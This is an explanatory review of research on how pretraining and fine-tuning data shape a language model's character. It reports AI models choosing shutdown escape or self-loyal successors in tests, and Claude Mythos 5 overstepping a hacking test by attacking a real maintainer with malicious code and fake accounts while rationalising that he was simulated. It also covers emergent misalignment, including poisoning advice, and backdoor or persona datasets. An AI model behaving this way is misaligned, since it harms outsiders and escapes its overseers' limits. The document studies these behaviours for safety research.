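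### Changing what a model learns about AI in pretraining

All of these experiments added text to models that had already finished pretraining. To find out whether the pretraining text itself matters, Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material.

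One model was trained on unfiltered web text. For another, documents on a blocklist were removed and replaced with more of the remaining text. The last two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The synthetic documents included news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

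The test consisted of 4,174 questions that each gave an AI assistant two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned option, which went against the developers' intentions, always had some practical appeal, such as more resources or escape from shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

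| Pretraining text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI led the models to make better choices, which supports the claim that ordinary web text teaches them to predict some misconduct from an AI. But the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the improvement can't be attributed to sinister portrayals alone. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect, limited to the questions those documents covered, while documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect that extended to other questions.

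The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned option 45% and 40% of the time, slightly less often than the 50% expected from random choice. On these short questions, pretraining seems to have given the model only a slight preference for the good option, and the model did not strongly predict that an AI would turn on its makers. A larger model might have learned to predict this from the same text, or might do so only in a long, vivid scene.

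The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. They tested the models on the questions that the documents covered, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added good examples. Pretraining text can therefore still influence a model after post-training.

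More surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had learned from badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of base training, the harm persisted after post-training. The effect of dark stories therefore depends on when they appear in training, and counting the good and bad AIs in the training text would not predict it.

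Post-training in this study was lighter than at a leading developer. It included no reinforcement learning on tasks, and its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not AIs that deceive or seek power. More thorough training might have reduced the gap between the models. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per condition, and in the tests the models only had to choose an action, not carry it out. Their examples of AIs behaving well have the same ambiguity as Anthropic's stories, because the documents usually explained why the AI had rejected the bad option.

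### Drama or unfamiliarity

The blackmail scene was both unfamiliar and dramatic, and either quality could have caused the misconduct. One of Anthropic's experiments changed the unfamiliarity but not the drama. The researchers took harmful requests from their existing safety training, kept the wording of each request, and added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never needed. Models trained on these versions improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests than models trained on plain chats.

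This training made the test setting more like the model's safety training but didn't give the model a better story to follow, so the improvement suggests that unfamiliarity had been part of the problem. However, the improvement was small, and some of the new system prompts tried to justify the harmful request, so the model may also have learned to resist bad excuses.

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, text about AI made a large difference even though the questions used a multiple-choice format that was familiar to the base models, with no tools and very little plot. These results point to the importance of content and show that a model can draw on what it has learned about AIs even when the form of the input is familiar.

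A proper test would vary the unfamiliar format and the dramatic story separately. The dilemma with the affair and the impending wipe could be presented both as a tool-using task and as a plain chat in which the model says what it would do. A dull scenario, in which the agent could save effort by cheating on an expense report, could be presented in the same two ways. If unfamiliarity alone causes the misconduct, tools should increase it in the dull scenario too. If the drama causes it, tools should make much less difference there. The dull scenario needs some temptation because a model with no opportunity to misbehave would behave well under any theory.

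Until someone runs this test, the most plausible reading combines the two explanations. On this reading, a gap in safety training makes the model less likely to behave as the Assistant, and the scene then helps determine what replaces it. A scene with a threatened AI and a guilty secret makes blackmail a likely continuation, whereas bare punctuation led Claude to write a harmless story about a cartographer. The content of the scene would then account for most of any shift towards the negative.

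### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked someone who had nothing to do with the test. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

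The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It may have behaved badly because it thought the situation was fictional. In August, AISI's researchers could not yet say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this by replaying the incident with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed words such as "persona" and "sim", and added up to 16 statements that implied or said outright that the maintainer was a real, unrelated human and that the model was on the real internet. They then either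 let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer.

After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 edits in place.

This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it lacked evidence that its target was real. It also counts against the comforting view that models misbehave in such tests because they can tell that nothing is at stake. It counts much less against the explanation that Kutasov and colleagues gave for the blackmail, which is that the model predicts what an AI in such a scene would do. Characters in a story normally treat the other characters as real, so telling the model that the victim is a real person would not change the plot, and might even raise the stakes.

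Other evidence gives better reason to doubt that a story about a dangerous AI caused this attack. When the researchers added a section to the summary whose heading told the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are rightly troubled by those three, but the direct order still stopped the model far more often than facts about the harm did. A character that wanted to hurt people would have had little reason to obey. The result fits better with a character trying to complete its assignment, which would treat the order as part of that assignment.

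The model's arguments about the maintainer suggest the same motive. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that could not support its answer. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a machine, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because no responsible exercise would involve attacking one. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Anthropic found that in separate incidents Claude also tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

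Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. They hypothesise that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them succeed. Kutasov and colleagues had thought a similar side effect of skills training unlikely in the case of Claude 4. The two explanations concern different models and different kinds of misconduct, so both could be right. The evidence for the newer explanation is indirect because AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

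The behaviour also appeared in other scenarios. In 100 simulated hacking challenges with varied targets, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the six other models. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not try this, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as failing to create an account. Later Claude models attacked far less often and usually described the attack as harmful or out of bounds, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their ethics.

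One part of the replay does fit the idea of a gap in safety training. Mythos 5 gave sound answers to direct questions, which are close to the chats that safety training has traditionally covered, but acted badly in the middle of a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be because the training carried over unevenly. If they are right, the unfamiliar setting weakened the Assistant's restraint, and the model acted as a single-minded problem-solver. Its published reasoning is about problems such as blocked email ports and contains no threats.

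## Whether training on odd but harmless text darkens the character

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small set of examples, can test what a model infers from odd text that involves no story about dangerous AI. Suppose the Assistant brings up dung or uses Victorian names for birds in every example. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write such answers, and under the persona selection model it does this partly by shifting the model towards the kind of character who would give them. If oddness alone implied a villain, fine-tuning on these odd but harmless examples should produce one.

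### Insecure code and the toxic persona

This research began in 2025 with an accidental finding by Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user was fed up with her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Such answers made up 20% of its replies to a selected set of questions and 5.9% of its replies to a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave them. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad or odd examples.

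In one control, models were trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for an educational purpose and the assistant supplied it. This training did not make the models misaligned, as one of the researchers pointed out in the comments on Bostock's *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025). Flawed code suggests a careless or malicious speaker when nobody asked for it, but a helpful one when the user did. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* (2025) describes a similar result from Anthropic, in which telling a model during training that the bad data was bad could stop the bad behaviour from spreading.

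*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after training. From 2.1 million features, they took 1,000 that had become more active and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused malicious answers. The toxic persona feature was the most effective at this. The passages that activate it most include German airmen joking about firing on a crowd and a schemer in fan fiction. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reproduces some of these passages. Most of the other nine features in the top ten involved sarcasm or fiction.

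The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining. Making one of them more active makes wrong advice more likely, so training on wrong advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits.

One comparison is evidence against oddness as the cause. Models trained on subtly wrong advice gave slightly more malicious answers than models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, even though the cartoonish advice is odder. Scoring may explain part of this difference, because the judge excluded absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and training on cartoonish advice produced more of them.

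Training a model on wrong advice does not always give it a villainous character, either. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* reports that training on OpenAI's wrong-advice data produced almost no misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 14B. Training them on answers to the same kinds of question, but written in the voice of an evil character, produced far more.

### Unpopular tastes, crude answers and swearing

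In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless answers to open questions about taste, in which the model said it liked unpopular music, architecture or atmospheres. The model then gave misaligned answers to the questions from the insecure-code study 15.9% of the time on average. Training on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when they were stated mildly and explained at length in the training answers. The results also held in Qwen2.5-32B.

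This is the strongest evidence that training on odd but harmless text darkens a model's character, but the tastes were not a fair sample of unpopular ones. Woodruff had noticed that models misaligned by other training, such as on lies or medical disinformation, tended to share certain unpopular tastes. Woodruff selected some of these and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more. The training may therefore have evoked a character that models already associated with those tastes. A fairer test would use unpopular tastes that misaligned models don't share.

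How a model expresses an unpopular taste may matter as well as the taste itself. One reader of the post suggested training a model to express such tastes sheepishly. Someone embarrassed to like an unfashionable band seems honest, while someone who announces it with a smirk wants a reaction, and we might expect them to say other shocking things.

Bostock trained GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, on 200 short answers written by Claude that were correct but mentioned excrement wherever possible. For example, the answer to what someone might find on a pavement was "Dog poo". The trained model then answered eight questions 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare, but they included a wish for instructions on hacking a government database and advice to mix household cleaning products. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions gave fewer harmful answers. Bostock published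 the scores only as plots, without a rate. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can cause 1–2% misalignment on these questions.

The control also changed the model less. Training loss measures how unlikely a model finds the text it is learning, and Bostock's crude answers started at about 6 nats, compared with about 3 for the ordinary ones. If the loss is the average for each token, it converts to a probability as follows:

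typical probability of a token = e^(−loss)

This gives about one in 400 for the crude answers and one in 20 for the ordinary ones. Both losses ended near 1 nat, so training on the crude answers had to change the model's predictions much more. This larger change would explain the result if a larger departure from the Assistant's usual answers meant a darker character.

A follow-up experiment suggests that odd text alone does not darken the character. *Will Non Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes rewriting the crude answers in the language of non-dualism, the spiritual teaching that the self and the world are one. The pavement answer became the claim that the excrement and the person walking past it are the same awareness. Before training, the model's loss on these answers was about 7 nats per token, which gives a typical token a probability of about one in 1,100 and makes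 the answers even less likely than the originals. Yet the trained model gave notably fewer harmful answers. When someone offered it a wish, it replied that all wishes come from a sense of lack. When the excrement was also removed from the training answers, the model's worst answer scored only 15 out of 100 for harm.

One reader objected that the model had probably learned the mystical style and ignored the crude content. This is a good objection to the claim that mysticism cured the crudeness, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about oddness, because the odder text still produced the milder character. The character also resembles the mystics that appeared when Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant. But the experiment used only one small model and the same rough scoring as Bostock's.

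Training on profanity produced a different character. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes adding heavy swearing to factual answers about Wikipedia topics while keeping the facts. Two other models filtered out rewrites that were hostile to the reader, leaving about 2,000. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on these, a judge model rated it badly misaligned. But the judge gave lower scores for swearing even when told to ignore it, so the author read the 75 answers with the worst scores. Ten were clearly malicious (the post misprints this as "1075") and two were only selfish. A model trained on the original, polite answers gave no malicious ones.

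The author concluded that all the answers fitted the sort of person who swears a lot. When asked for a wish, the model might name an FBI file on the rock band The Doors. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed a global minimum wage or a ban on fossil fuels. One reply was menacing, with the speaker demanding help to find a woman who had left them. So the character darkened somewhat, but it was usually a rude person with strong opinions.

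Judges can also find misalignment after training on ordinary data. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B looked misaligned under the usual scoring after training on several benign datasets. The researchers read the answers by hand and found only traces of misalignment, with no consistent evil character behind them. Some answers scored as misaligned were just poor advice, and others had drifted into fiction without answering the question.

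OpenAI's researchers ran the most informative test of unfamiliar text that is neither crude nor provocative. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mostly benign human-written answers and code, which differ in style from the model's own writing. Within five to ten training steps, the model began to give garbled answers, some of which counted as misaligned. One answer, about keeping a neighbour off the lawn, began with a polite request and ended with urinating on the grass to assert dominance. When the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment fell below 1% for every dataset. Having GPT-4o lightly reword the training text also reduced both incoherence and misalignment.

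The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, which fits a lost or damaged Assistant character better than a shift to a villainous one. The posts about tastes, crude answers and swearing didn't measure this feature, so they can't show whether the toxic persona was responsible for their models' malicious answers.

### Old bird names and Hitler's favourite composer

In a later study, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. According to their summary, quoted in Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), the model behaved as if it were in the 19th century even on subjects unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The training made the model old-fashioned rather than villainous, although obsolete bird names are at least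 as strange an output for a chatbot as a preference for unpopular music.

A commenter on Schneier's post gives a plausible explanation. Pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers, but no modern speakers who use 19th-century names only for birds. The bird names are therefore more likely to come from a speaker who is consistently Victorian, even though nothing else in the training examples was Victorian.

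The same study shows that training on harmless text can produce a very dark character. The researchers trained a model on 90 details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless and fitted many other people, but the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. If, for illustration, each detail were only twice as likely to be true of Hitler as of someone else, and the details were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds that they describe Hitler by 1,024, and 20 would multiply those odds by about a million. Checking examples one at a time could therefore miss the person they describe together.

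### Oddness, disapproval or a familiar type

This table compares the experiments by who would normally produce the training text. Its second and third columns are judgements, not measurements.

| Training text | Do people disapprove? | Familiar speaker | Character after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, unannounced | Yes | Saboteur | Sometimes a villain |
| Unpopular tastes | Mildly | Provocateur | Sometimes malicious |
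| Crude but correct answers | Mildly | Someone out to shock | Occasionally malicious |
| Facts with swearing | Mildly | Foul-mouthed person | Rude, occasionally malicious |
| Mystical answers | No | Spiritual teacher | Mystic |
| Old bird names | No | Victorian naturalist | 19th-century speaker |
| Details of Hitler's life | No, taken singly | Hitler | Hitler |

All seven kinds of text are odd things for an assistant to write unprompted, so oddness can't explain why the results differ. Social disapproval is a better explanation because it fits the first six rows and would explain why polite mysticism and old bird names produced no villainous character. It doesn't explain the result for the details of Hitler's life, which contained nothing that anyone would object to.

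Likeness to a familiar type of person could explain the result in every row. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends a more general version, in which a persona is a set of traits that occur together in pretraining text, and training that brings out some of them tends to bring out the rest. Disapproval would then matter because people who break one social norm in public are more likely to break others, at least in the text that models learn from.

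However, that explanation is easy to apply after the result is known. If the crude answers had produced a jolly farmer, that result would have seemed just as natural. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* notes that a survey of experts, registered in advance, failed to predict emergent misalignment. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data caused, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86% of trials, so the examples contain clues that people often miss.

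Those datasets also show that training text can darken a model's character without seeming odd to a reader. They can't show how often this happens by chance, because the search kept whatever produced the effect, as it did with optimised strings.

One reader of Woodruff's post proposed a way to test whether training on unpopular tastes makes a model favour unpopular views in general or turns it into a villain. Claude already holds some unpopular but well-meant opinions, for example that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. After the training, it should still criticise that advice in the first case and start recommending it in the second.

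*Context Awareness* offers indirect evidence that an unusual character need not be a dangerous one. It took 11 versions of each model, each trained to have a particular personality, and fine-tuned them on data that normally causes emergent misalignment. In Qwen 2.5 7B, every personality reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers, even the humorous, poetic and mathematical ones. The pattern mostly held in Llama 3.1 8B, but sarcasm training made that model far more vulnerable. Sarcasm is also prominent among OpenAI's features, and its effect in Llama would be hard to explain if every departure from the usual Assistant were equally risky. The experiment does not yet show whether the personalities mattered or any extra training would have helped, because the controls were unfinished.

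### A worse cast or worse casting

A fine-tuned model could give dark answers because all its characters have become worse, or because it now plays a bad one more often. *Persona Corruption and Role Miscasting*, a 2026 study, calls these possibilities persona corruption and role miscasting. If behaviour depends mainly on the role a model is playing, the chance of a bad answer is:

P(bad answer | context) = Σ P(bad answer | role) × P(role | context), summed over roles

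Corruption raises the first term for every role, while miscasting raises the second term for bad roles. If more of the characters that replace the Assistant were dark, that would be a form of miscasting, but corruption could make the Assistant itself darker without replacing it.

The researchers measured the internal positions of 48 to 200 roles in several families of models, before and after fine-tuning. All the roles moved in roughly the same direction, but this also happened in a control model that stayed well behaved, so the common shift may be an effect of narrow fine-tuning rather than evidence of corruption. Within each family, misalignment was greater when the Assistant had moved further from its old position than the other roles had. The researchers interpret this as a sign of miscasting.

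They call their results suggestive, and only the Qwen family had enough fine-tuned models for a meaningful statistical test. Another control model, which had become incoherent but not malicious, also showed a large separation between the Assistant and the model's default state, so a large separation alone doesn't show that a model has turned dark.

A third possibility is persona-model collapse, the loss of a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The evidence for it conflicts. The differences between characters took up fewer dimensions in Qwen3-235B after harmful training, but *Persona Corruption and Role Miscasting* reports that they took up more in every fine-tuned model it covers, including the controls. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests testing this directly by training a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve how its other characters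 answer questionnaires. If the Assistant still turns harmful, a shift towards harmful characters can occur without collapse.

Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, found that the way models internally represent personality traits hardly changed after harmful fine-tuning. They focused on directions that separate socially good traits from bad ones, including the "evil" direction and one of their own, the Semantic Valence Vector. Removing such directions raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying them reduced it to less than 3%. Directions taken from an ordinary chat model still worked in its harmfully fine-tuned versions.

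Surprisingly, removing a direction named "evil" makes a model worse. The direction may work as a scale from nasty to nice, so that a model without it can't stay at the nice end. The stable map is evidence against a wholesale rewriting of the model's characters. It is compatible with miscasting, and also with a uniform shift, since moving every character by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged.

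Other work suggests that harmful training both weakens the Assistant and strengthens dark characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that such training in four open models amplified features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to the Assistant's identity. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in previously well-behaved models. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it.

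Those studies used harmful training data, so they don't show what odd but harmless text would do. If odd text only moves a model away from the Assistant character, the same measurements on a model trained on bird names or mystical answers should show weaker Assistant features without stronger villain features.

### How training differs from a strange prompt

These results apply only partly to a user who types something strange. In fine-tuning, the Assistant itself writes the odd text, usually in reply to an ordinary question. This is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than the same text in a user's message, because a patient assistant could easily be the one replying to a scrambled or eccentric message.

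One commenter on Bostock's post suggested that models have learned how chatbots normally talk from the many descriptions in their training data. When further training makes the Assistant talk strangely, the smallest change that explains it may be a switch to the "evil version of ChatGPT" that users bring out with jailbreaks. The commenter had a DeepSeek base model play an ordinary chatbot about 30 times, and only one answer resembled emergent misalignment, so the model seemed to have learned what normal chatbots are like. But if this explanation were right, the mystical answers should also have brought out the evil chatbot, and they mostly didn't.

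Training also provides far more evidence than most prompts do. Even Bostock's small dataset showed the model 200 examples three times each. Training also favours the change that fits the examples most efficiently. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't push the model towards general misbehaviour in this way.

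What a model learns as the Assistant also spreads further than what it learns as another character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a model under prompts for other characters, including a playful mentor and a competitor. When the researchers first brought these characters closer to the model's default one, the cheating it later learned spread much more widely. A score for how confined the cheating stayed fell from 18.5 points to about zero for the mentor, and from 34.6 to 2.0 for the competitor.

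There are also signs that prompts and training act on the same characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that when a prompt leads to an evil reply, the "evil" direction becomes active before the model starts writing, and it uses such directions to study changes caused by training too. The write-up of the profanity experiment reports that models told to swear could show misalignment without any fine-tuning. A closer comparison would put Bostock's crude answers into a conversation, first as the Assistant's own earlier replies and then in the user's messages. If only the first made the next reply darker, the model would be responding to who had said the odd thing, and a strange message from a user would be much less likely to bring out a hostile character.
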